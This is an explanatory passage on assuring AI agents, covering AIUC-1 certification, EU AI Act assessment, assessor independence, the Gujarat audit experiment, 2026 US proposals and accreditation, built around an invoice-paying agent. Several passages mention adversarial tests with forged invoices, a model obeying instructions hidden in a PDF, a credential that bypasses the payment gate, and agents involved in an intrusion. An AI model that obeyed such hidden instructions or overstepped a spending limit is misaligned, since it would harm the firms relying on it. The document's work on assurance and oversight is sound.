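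A buyer can thus learn from the certificate alone that the agent met AIUC's criteria, but has to look in the underlying report for any particular bound. AIUC told the regulators that certification should not imply "a guarantee of safety". Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, was less careful when it announced that its certification "validates" that its agents "operate safely". The missing detail also matters for products similar to the invoice agent. In November, Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported that BlackLine called itself the first agent-based platform for financial operations to earn the certificate. A customer of such a platform would still need to ask which agents, tools and limits the assessment covered.

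### Auditing, testing and insurance under AIUC-1

Accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British certifier's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes the technical side as thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, with quarterly tests of the agent's behaviour.

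Sensiba describes developers fixing the weaknesses found in testing before they receive a certificate, which benefits the buyer. But a developer can fix how the agent handles the one forged invoice that fooled it and still leave it open to a slightly different one, so the buyer should ask how the tester checked the repair. The time between tests also matters, because the larger firm handles 2,000 invoices a month, or about 6,000 between quarterly tests.

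Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, considers the certificate useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, but objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data flows. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

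AIUC partly answered the complaint about scope in its response to the Financial Stability Board. It proposed definitions of an AI agent and of an "operating envelope", which includes the approved tools, limits and approval requirements. If every certificate came with such an envelope, a buyer could see at once whether it included the €5,000 ceiling. But these were proposals for the Board's glossary, not requirements for certificate holders.

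Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss.

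The reply is reasonable for losses that the policy covers, but weaker for losses that it doesn't cover or that nobody notices, as might happen if the agent slowly leaked one supplier's prices to another. There has also been little time to observe the incentive's effects. According to AgentCertified, the voice-software company ElevenLabs took out the first policy backed by AIUC-1 in February 2026.

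Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author joined the AIUC-1 consortium, defends the standard by arguing that organisations without one improvise, usually poorly. A buyer would probably learn more from a quarterly test report than from a home-made questionnaire, despite any flaws in the commercial arrangement.

In October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in a combined offering. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. For the invoice agent, the SOC 2 part could show who was able to change the payment limit, and the AIUC-1 part could show how the agent behaved when testers attacked the limit, but neither part sets a limit if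 the developer has not. The two parts fit together only if they cover the same agent over the same period.

### Assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to undergo conformity assessment before they go on the market. Internal control is one of the two main routes in Article 43. The provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, then signs an EU declaration of conformity without needing an outsider to examine the system first.

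Under the other route, the provider applies to a notified body, an assessor that an EU country has designated. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it carries out its own. Its certificate lasts up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Some later changes to the system require a new assessment.

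The Act has no separate category for agents. The route depends on what the agent is for:

| Intended use of the agent | Assessment before sale |
|---|---|
| Paying a firm's invoices | None, because this use is not high-risk |
| Ranking job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness | Internal control |
| Recognising people's emotions from their faces | Internal control if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
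| Acting as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The procedure in that product's own law, often with a notified body |

The Act therefore requires assessment of an art installation that reads visitors' faces, but not of an agent that could empty a company's bank account. The Act is mainly concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a wrongly paid invoice is usually a commercial loss. The supplier of the agent's general-purpose model has its own duties under the Act, but they do not include a conformity assessment of the agent.

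The Act requires risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness in general terms, so an assessor would not automatically check the spending ceiling of even a high-risk agent. The assessor would check it if the provider had listed overspending as a risk and the ceiling as the measure against it.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn those general terms into technical detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The work has run well past its 2025 target. Modulos, a seller of compliance software, reports that the Official Journal cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026.

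EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, which Article 17 requires. Whether a provider of an emotion recognition system can avoid a notified body depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which concern the AI system itself, so applying EN 18286 alone is not enough. The standard also does not set out how to test whether an agent keeps to a limit.

The deadlines have also moved. The main high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Governance Handbook, an online guide, records an agreement of 7 May 2026 on a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The package moves the date to December 2027 for the Annex III uses, including recruitment, credit and emotion recognition, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company selling a recruitment agent therefore has until December 2027 to complete even the internal procedure.

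### A self-certified emotion-recognition system

Autischer and colleagues carried out a full self-assessment of a high-risk system. They started from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and the film changes with the viewer's emotions. Nobody was still developing its original software, EmoPy, so the team rebuilt the model as EmoTorch to be able to fix any problems they found. They accepted that the rebuilt model might not always match the original. Their result therefore applies to EmoTorch and not to the installation that visitors saw in New York in 2018.

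The team took its requirements from the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire by the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team assessed only reliability and fairness, because it had no time for the other dimensions that also carried medium risk. It did not assess autonomy and control, the dimension closest to an agent's bounds.

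The rebuilt model chose among four emotions and was right about 54 per cent of the time. The existing documents reported accuracy but gave no sign of a problem that testing exposed. The model's average confidence was only about 27 per cent, when pure indecision among four options would give 25. The team also measured entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probabilities *p* over the options:

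H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With four options, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.386, and the model scored 1.38. It was often right, but it was barely more confident in its first choice than in the others, so its confidence scores were useless for detecting mistakes.

The team then enlarged the model, changed its training and added images with labels for age, gender and race. Accuracy rose to 68.19 per cent, above the minimum of 60, while confidence rose to 78.7 per cent and entropy fell to 0.53. Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence as an improvement in reliability. But if that figure is an average over all predictions, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points.

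On fairness, the largest gap in accuracy between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which the team judged acceptable. Accuracy for people over 70 was only 45.61 per cent. The team did not fix this because they could find no more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They said it would have to be fixed before certification for other uses. EmoTorch passed on both dimensions.

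The assessment led to improvements, but it did not make the system lawful to sell under the Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not one of the Act's assessment procedures. A provider would still need a quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after sale and an EU declaration of conformity. It would also have to rule out prohibited uses, because the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes. Self-assessment could not have been enough for this system, because the relevant harmonised standards were missing and Article 43 would therefore have required a notified body to assess it.

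### From a certified firm to an agent that keeps its bounds

A salesperson who says "we are certified, so our agent stays within bounds" is relying on several unstated premises:

1. The certificate covers the part of the firm that built this agent.
2. The firm built the agent in the way it showed the auditors.
3. That way of working required someone to set and test the €5,000 ceiling.
4. An agent built and tested in that way keeps to the ceiling.
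5. The buyer is running the same agent, with settings that preserve the ceiling.

A firm that has certified only its consulting business or an older product can still truthfully call itself certified. A buyer can check the scope by reading the certificate and asking which teams and products it covers.

It is harder to know whether the firm works as it told the auditors. They see samples of records, and a dishonest firm can prepare for their visit. PIP, a French maker of breast implants, did this while using unapproved silicone. A type 2 SOC 2 report is better evidence of how the firm works than a review of written procedures, because the accountant tests records from a period of actual work.

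ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 do not set a payment limit. The developer's own documents determine whether anyone had to set one, so a buyer who wants a €5,000 limit has to find that figure in the developer's risk assessment, rule file or test report.

The weakest step is inferring from good work that the agent is sound. Competent people following a sensible procedure can still build an agent that acts on a forged invoice. The documents for EmoTorch's first version reported its accuracy correctly but did not cover the problem with its confidence. The design of the gate can support this step for an enforced ceiling, but a behavioural ceiling needs test results, which a certificate for the developer's management system does not contain.

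Finally, the buyer may make a change that weakens the limits on the agent without invalidating the developer's certificate. For example, an administrator could give the agent a second bank credential that bypasses the gate. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certifications of a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

The certificate can still be evidence, even though the conclusion does not follow from it. Its strength depends on how much more often developers of sound agents obtain one than developers of unsound agents. Suppose a buyer thinks 70 per cent of agents on the market keep to their ceiling. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the sound agents come from certified firms, and 40 per cent of the unsound ones do too. Learning that the firm is certified then raises the probability that its agent is sound from 70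 to about 78 per cent:

0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.78

Suppose the buyer instead ignores the certificate and commissions a direct test of the ceiling. Every sound agent passes this test, and one unsound agent in ten passes by luck. A pass raises the probability that the agent is sound from 70 to about 96 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a buyer with money for only one kind of evidence should usually test the ceiling.

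## First, second and third parties: who does the assessing

A buyer who wants a direct test of the €5,000 ceiling still has to decide who should run it. The developer could test its own agent and publish the result. The buyer could try the agent on a batch of old invoices with a few forgeries mixed in. Or they could have an outsider with no stake in the sale run the test. ISO/IEC 17000 calls these first-party, second-party and third-party assessment, though it defines them in ways that many buyers would not expect.

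### The three parties

ISO/IEC calls an assessment activity first-party if the person or organisation performing it provides the object being assessed or is that object. Its examples of first parties also include designers, owners, investors and advertisers. A second party is someone with a "user interest" in the object, such as a purchaser, a potential customer or an organisation that represents them. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

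These labels apply to activities, not organisations. A testing firm does second-party work when it attacks the payment gate under a buyer's direction, and it could do third-party work on another developer's gate the following week. Only a third party's attestation counts as certification, so a developer that describes its agent as "certified by our safety team" is misusing the word.

Independence means freedom from another's "control or authority". Impartiality means "objectivity with regard to the outcome", which the standard explains as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. An assessor can have either one without the other. A rival developer that tests the invoice agent is independent of the agent's maker, but it has an interest in seeing the agent overpay. The maker's own test team may be impartial, but it isn't independent because its manager can cancel the test.

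The definition of a third party requires independence but does not mention impartiality. An assessor can therefore be a third party and still have a reason to prefer one result.

### Hard cases

If a developer hires an outside consultant to carry out its internal audit, the audit is still first-party if the consultant acts on the developer's behalf and under its control. Much AI testing may fall into this category. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the largest developers, includes under "third-party assessments" work that extends a developer's own capacity, for example in a specialised field or during a busy period of testing. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating safety claims. If the developer directs it, ISO/IEC would call it first-party, even if the developer's safety report calls it something else.

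ISO/IEC list regulators among the second parties when they implement laws that protect consumers and the public, because they act for the people who use the product. A regulator's approval of the invoice agent would therefore not be a certification, however thorough the work behind it. But the numbers one to three are not a ranking, and the approval could easily be better evidence than a certification, since someone who acts for the users has every reason to look for faults. A regulator's approval also doesn't show who did the checking, because a regulator may delegate checks to the manufacturer's own employees, as the US aviation regulator did with Boeing.

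A government institute that tests models by agreement is harder to classify. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework that lets federal officials spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks, according to Newsday (2026). In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter urging the president to make the framework public. No developer controls the officials who run these tests. But they represent the public, and their government buys AI itself, so they probably have a user interest and belong with the second parties. Unlike the regulators in ISO/IEC's example, they need the developer's consent to test and to come back the next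 year. This doesn't give the developer control over them, but it puts them in a weaker position than an inspector with a warrant.

ISO/IEC do not mention insurers. An insurer that covers the developer's liability takes no orders from the developer and does not use the agent, so it fits the definition of a third party. But its interest in the result changes over time. Before it sells the policy, it wants to know the real risk, though it also wants the premium. After the agent sends €20,000 to a fraudster, the insurer might save money if an assessor found that the agent had kept to its bounds. An insurer that covers the buyer's losses is closer to a second party. AIUC is both certifier and insurer, so it would need to keep the two roles separate.

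An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is still a third party, like the laboratory that a kettle manufacturer pays, because payment alone does not give the developer control. But a contract can transfer control a little at a time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers usually give outsiders confidential access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can have substantial influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. If the developer of the invoice agent could exclude forged invoices from the test, set the date and suppress the report, its auditor would be a third party in name only, and an outsider would have to read the contract to find out.

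An auditor may also have helped to build what it assesses. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Nobody needs to control such a firm for its objectivity to be in doubt, because a bad result would reflect on its own earlier work. (Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments.)

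### The case for using a third party

The argument for third-party assessment assumes that developers know more about their agents than buyers do and have a reason to overstate how well the agents behave. It also assumes that an outsider can find out the truth and will report it. If these assumptions are correct, a buyer can learn from an outsider what the developer would not have disclosed. Each assumption is open to a reasonable objection.

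The developer of the invoice agent has information that the buyer lacks, such as the gate's source code, the configuration of its servers and the records of tests that went badly. Publishing everything would not remove this difference, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, as Brundage and colleagues argue.

But a developer may know less about how its agent behaves than about how it was built. OpenAI, for example, was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the ceiling exists only in the model's instructions, the developer may not know how the model would respond to a new type of forgery. An assessor then has to produce evidence that nobody yet has, which takes longer and costs more than uncovering what a developer is hiding.

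A developer seems to have an obvious motive to overstate, since a promise about safety helps to sell the agent. But it also has a reason to be careful with its promises, because it will lose customers and perhaps lawsuits if its agents overpay. As with AIUC's insurance, that incentive is weak for failures that nobody notices or can trace to the agent. A developer may also overstate without being dishonest, since a team that has spent a year building a payment gate will tend to believe that it works.

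#### Whether outsiders can find out

Most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to Brundage and colleagues. This would seriously limit an assessment of the invoice agent, because an assessor with only the public version, like the buyer, could not tell an enforced ceiling from a behavioural one.

Some developers have begun to offer assessors more access. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of making the results useful. An assessor with full access may still measure the wrong thing. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that it remains "notoriously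 difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

People who can do this work are scarce. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists skills, quality, access to information and innovation among the market's challenges. Desai says the work needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers operate, while auditors understand controls and evidence, and neither group can automatically assess every aspect of an AI system. Assessing the invoice agent requires both trying to trick it into a payment and checking that the list of approvals is genuine, which may take two different people.

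Desai, who has an interest in selling assessments, accepts that a process too expensive for small developers would leave gaps in the market. But one outside assessor can save many buyers from doing the same work. If 500 firms each spent €4,000 on checking the same gate, they would spend €2 million in total, whereas an assessor might charge the developer €100,000 to check it once. The saving depends on how similar the firms are, because each would still have to check its own bank credentials and network settings. If those checks are most of the work, the shared assessment saves much less.

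#### Government testing and liability

Government assessment is an alternative for those who doubt that private assessors can do the job. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for advanced AI, notes that there are only about five leading developers. A government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors built from nothing.

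The same comment shows the risk in relying on one public body. Under the proposal, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each leading model before release. But CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI's staff and equipment would therefore limit how much the evaluation mattered. The argument from small numbers also applies only to the companies that train the most capable models. Far more companies build agents on top of those models, and a government office is unlikely to have time to assess every agent they build.

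Liability doesn't require inspectors. If developers have to pay for the harm their agents cause, they have a reason to prevent it, and the Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop that gives other duties their force. For a firm that buys an invoice agent, the main weakness of liability is that it takes effect after the money is gone. The firm would also have to show what happened, perhaps from logs that the developer holds. Liability probably works better alongside assessment than in place of it, because a developer that expects to pay for failures has more reason to want an honest test.

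#### Whether outsiders will say so

The invented example of a direct test, in which a pass raised the probability of a sound agent from 70 to about 96 per cent, assumed that the tester reported every failure. Suppose the tester instead conceals half of the failures it finds. An unsound agent passes by luck one time in ten, as before, and now also passes in half of the remaining cases:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

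After a pass, the probability that the agent is sound is then

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.55) ≈ 0.81

The pass has raised the buyer's confidence by 11 percentage points instead of 26, although the test itself was just as good.

An assessor might keep quiet to win next year's contract, or to keep the access its work depends on. Some organisations are more exposed to this pressure than others. Redwood Research was one of the outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood wrote that it does not depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be a setback but would not threaten its existence. Losing those relationships would be a much greater threat to a firm that earns most of its income from three or four developers.

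### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors report what they find comes from audits of factory emissions in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement.

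The experiment covered 473 plants. A randomly chosen half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

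Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings lay just below the limit, where an auditor might place an invented number. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, 93 plants in 100 received a clean report and only 41 deserved one. A plant with a clean report therefore had about a 44 per cent chance of complying:

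41 / 93 ≈ 0.44

Someone who knew only the overall rate and had read no reports would have estimated 41 per cent. The regulator could learn almost nothing from the audits the plants were paying for.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old one, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

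The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might have had little effect without back-checks, and the better fee may have mattered because it paid for real measurements.

#### How far the result carries over to agents

The Gujarat case shows that auditors can meet ISO/IEC's definition of a third party and still produce nearly worthless reports. This is a good reason to worry about any AI developer that chooses and pays its own assessor, but it does not show that AI assessors are already filing false reports nearly as often as Gujarat's environmental auditors did. The law required the Gujarat plants to have audits, and the plants mostly wanted a low price. Some buyers of AI assessments, however, want to find weaknesses in their systems, if only because customers would find them later.

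Back-checks can work for the payment ceiling much as they do for a chimney. A second team could rerun a random sample of the auditor's test invoices on the same version of the agent. If the gate let a €6,000 order through in the auditor's test, it would do so again in the rerun. A behavioural ceiling is harder to back-check because the model may pay a forged invoice on one run and refuse it on the next. The second team would have to compare failure rates over many runs, and even an honest auditor's figures would not match exactly.

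Random assignment would be harder to copy. The plants in Gujarat had to be audited, but a developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can leave a voluntary scheme or move to one that lets it choose. The owner of a popular scheme could still make random assignment a condition of its certificate. Random assignment would also require enough competent assessors. If only two of six firms understood forged invoices, most developers would be assigned an auditor that didn't.

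Even with all of these reforms, a developer could influence the assessment indirectly by choosing its scope. An emissions limit applies to every plant, but an agent's developer usually decides what to claim and under which assumptions, so an honest auditor could report accurately on a claim that doesn't address what the buyer wants to know. A reform modelled on Gujarat would therefore also need someone other than the developer to set the scope of the test.

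Finally, the factories already knew how to pollute less. But a developer that learns from an honest report that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a PDF may not know how to stop this behavior, though it can usually add a gate.

### Rules and proposals in 2026

Self-assessment is still the norm in law. A survey of twenty jurisdictions counted 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by a third party. The EU AI Act is typical in letting providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses.

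#### The White House Accord

In the United States, the most prominent commitment to outside assessment is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have under the accord: internal controls over its most advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

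In ISO/IEC's terms, three of the four layers are first-party. The board committee may consist of directors with no other ties to the company, but it is still part of the organisation under assessment. Only the external auditor could be a third party, and only if the company does not control the audit.

One of the internal controls, which directly concerns bounds, is that companies should make sure their models do not hack into technical systems or access them in unintended ways. An assessor would need a more precise requirement, because "unintended" depends on what somebody intended and whether they wrote it down. The accord creates no regulatory duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

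The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, they will announce a timetable for the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they aim to have held a first board committee review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, the companies may also hire their auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

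Auditors soon criticised the accord. Desai objects that it does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could honour the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality review. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also asks for rules, partly because they would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

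Both firms sell audits and would gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but the gap they describe is real and not new. When the White House announced an earlier set of voluntary commitments in 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology.

#### Frontier AI Auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, describes what an outside auditor should do much more fully. It proposes that independent experts verify the leading AI developers' safety and security claims, using deep access to confidential information. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a sound model can still do harm in a badly run organisation.

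The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit:

| Level | What the proposal says about it |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on information from the company. Recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers. |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. A near-term goal for the most advanced developers. |
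| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted. Not yet feasible. |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Not yet feasible. |

A buyer could use such a scale to see what the auditor had taken on trust. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent tells an auditor that the model tested is the same as the model on sale. At a low level the auditor might accept this, but at a higher level would want to confirm it. The bottom of the table means that no auditor of a leading AI company can yet rule out serious deception by that company, which is a useful corrective to ambitious marketing.

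Brundage and colleagues also address some of the problems seen in Gujarat. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between the industry and audit firms. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They think auditors should be able to set their own test criteria instead of just confirming the company's, which would help with the problem of scope.

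Several authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Two work for AIUC and one for UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. Others belong to METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems. The paper states that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

#### Bills and conditions

Congress has considered making outside verification part of federal law. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, puts independent verification, transparency and whistleblower protection in one subtitle. The grouping makes sense because an employee who can safely report a suppressed test gives the verifier information that no contract would provide.

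Other proposals differ mainly in who would do the assessing. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes plans for a market of "independent verification organizations" that certify models against particular claims, a single independent or semi-independent testing body, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. A market suits the invoice agent best, since it could grow with the number of agents, but it comes closest to the old system in Gujarat. An assessor inside the company would have the best view of the company's logs and configuration, but would probably find it hardest to stay independent of the people they work with.

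CDT has drawn up eight conditions that third-party assessment must meet to be effective, and starts from how easily such schemes fail. They may overlook the most important risks or the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. A 2021 New York City law, for example, requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A law on payment agents could fail in the same way if it covered only agents that pay without human approval, because a firm could avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on every invoice without reading it.

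Miranda Bogen, a CDT author and former responsible-AI lead at Meta, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testing alone will not make the most advanced models safe. The pollution figures from Gujarat suggest that audits can change behaviour, but those reports went to a regulator with the power to punish. If an unfavourable report on the invoice agent goes only to its developer, the developer can fix the fault, or ignore the report and keep selling the agent.

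The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) contains the idea closest to Gujarat's central pool. It objects that claims about AI safety now rest on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select, and it proposes a clearinghouse to fund and accredit evaluators. Separate funding would remove much of the temptation to please the developer, but whoever ran the clearinghouse would still have to work out which evaluators were competent to test an agent.

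## Accreditation: who checks the assessors

Suppose the developer of the invoice-paying agent sends a buyer a test report from a laboratory the buyer has never heard of. According to the report, payment gate 2.1 blocked every unapproved order above €5,000. The buyer, who could not judge the agent, is hardly better able to judge whether this laboratory knows how to attack a payment gate.

ISO/IEC define accreditation as a third party's attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific assessment tasks. An accreditation body examines the laboratory, the laboratory tests the gate, and a certifier uses the results to decide whether to certify the gate. The accreditation body vouches only for the assessors, and it forbids them to use its symbol in a way that suggests it has approved a product.

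### What an accreditation body does

ISO/IEC 17011 sets out the requirements for accreditation bodies. A laboratory that wants accreditation for testing payment gates must first state a scope, which names the products it tests, the characteristics it examines and the types of test it performs. A laboratory accredited for testing kettles cannot use that accreditation to support a report on payment gates. The applicant also signs an agreement to give the accreditation body access to its premises, staff and records and to report significant changes.

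The assessment team first reviews the laboratory's documents, and the accreditation body can stop there if the documents are poor. Otherwise the team moves on to witnessing, which means watching the laboratory's testers at work, for example as they try to get an unapproved payment past a gate. The accreditation body must examine a representative sample of the laboratory's activities and justify any decision not to witness. The team may include a technical expert with no training as an assessor, which helps because few people understand both audits and attacks on AI models.

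The laboratory then has to explain and correct any failings. The team may point out weaknesses but may not recommend specific solutions, so that it never assesses its own advice. Someone who took no part in the assessment makes the accreditation decision.

Accreditation also involves surveillance. ANAB, an American accreditation body, assesses certifiers of management systems at least once a year, according to its *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022). The accreditation cycle normally lasts five years, with a reaccreditation assessment before it ends.

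Witnessing covers only a small part of an assessor's work, and the auditors know when someone is watching them. IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) sets the international rules for witnessing certifiers of management systems. Someone asked European Accreditation whether those rules set a minimum, given that some certifiers issue fewer than 50 certificates a year and others more than 1,500. European Accreditation answered in *Question 45.8 ISO/IEC 17021-1* (2023) that the minimum can be understood as one witnessed audit for each selected industry code, and possibly more for a certifier with many clients.

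Accreditation bodies charge fees to the assessors they supervise, which resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. But they are not allowed to sell testing, certification or consultancy, so they have no income from those services to protect. An assessor may also be unable to switch to another accreditation body. In Ireland, for example, a single body, INAB, accredits all certifiers of data protection schemes, according to the country's data protection regulator, DPC (2024).

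#### Suspension and withdrawal

The accreditation body's main sanction is to suspend or withdraw accreditation. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, usually suspends accreditation for up to three months, and exceptionally for up to nine (*Sanctions*). In the year to June 2026, it imposed 36 total suspensions and 25 total withdrawals. Most involved testing and medical laboratories; four of the suspensions and two of the withdrawals involved certification bodies. These figures show that UKAS uses its powers, but they don't show how many bad assessors it misses.

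A case in Dubai shows how an accreditation body can miss a certifier that doesn't audit properly. Journalists from the newspaper XPRESS posed as directors of a non-existent electrical firm and bought a quality-management certificate from an accredited certifier, the Bureau of Assessment Services. Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance* reported that the city's accreditation centre investigated and withdrew the certifier's accreditation within three months of the journalists' story. The centre acted quickly, but only after outsiders had bought a certificate for a firm that any real audit would have shown did not exist.

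The withdrawal also cast doubt on those certificates, including any that had been earned honestly. If the certifier of payment gate 2.1 had its accreditation withdrawn, the gate would work as before, but its certificate would be much weaker evidence. An assessor that loses its accreditation has to inform its affected clients, but the client here is the gate's developer, so the firm that bought the gate might never hear about it.

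### Which standard applies to which assessor

Different kinds of assessor have to meet different standards:

| Assessor | Standard | Possible work on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Attack the payment gate and report the results |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | Decide whether gate 2.1 meets its Security Target |
| Certifier of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Audit how the developer manages its work on AI |

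Accreditation bodies began accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024, under the general rules. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, added requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI. Firms have continued to join the market. In July 2026 the American accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation to certify organisations on an international AI governance standard (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*).

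A certifier with this accreditation has shown that it can audit an organisation, but nobody has checked whether it can trick an agent into overpaying. An audit firm may hold several accreditations and mention them all in one brochure, so the buyer should check which standard and scope apply to a given report.

### Who checks the accreditation bodies

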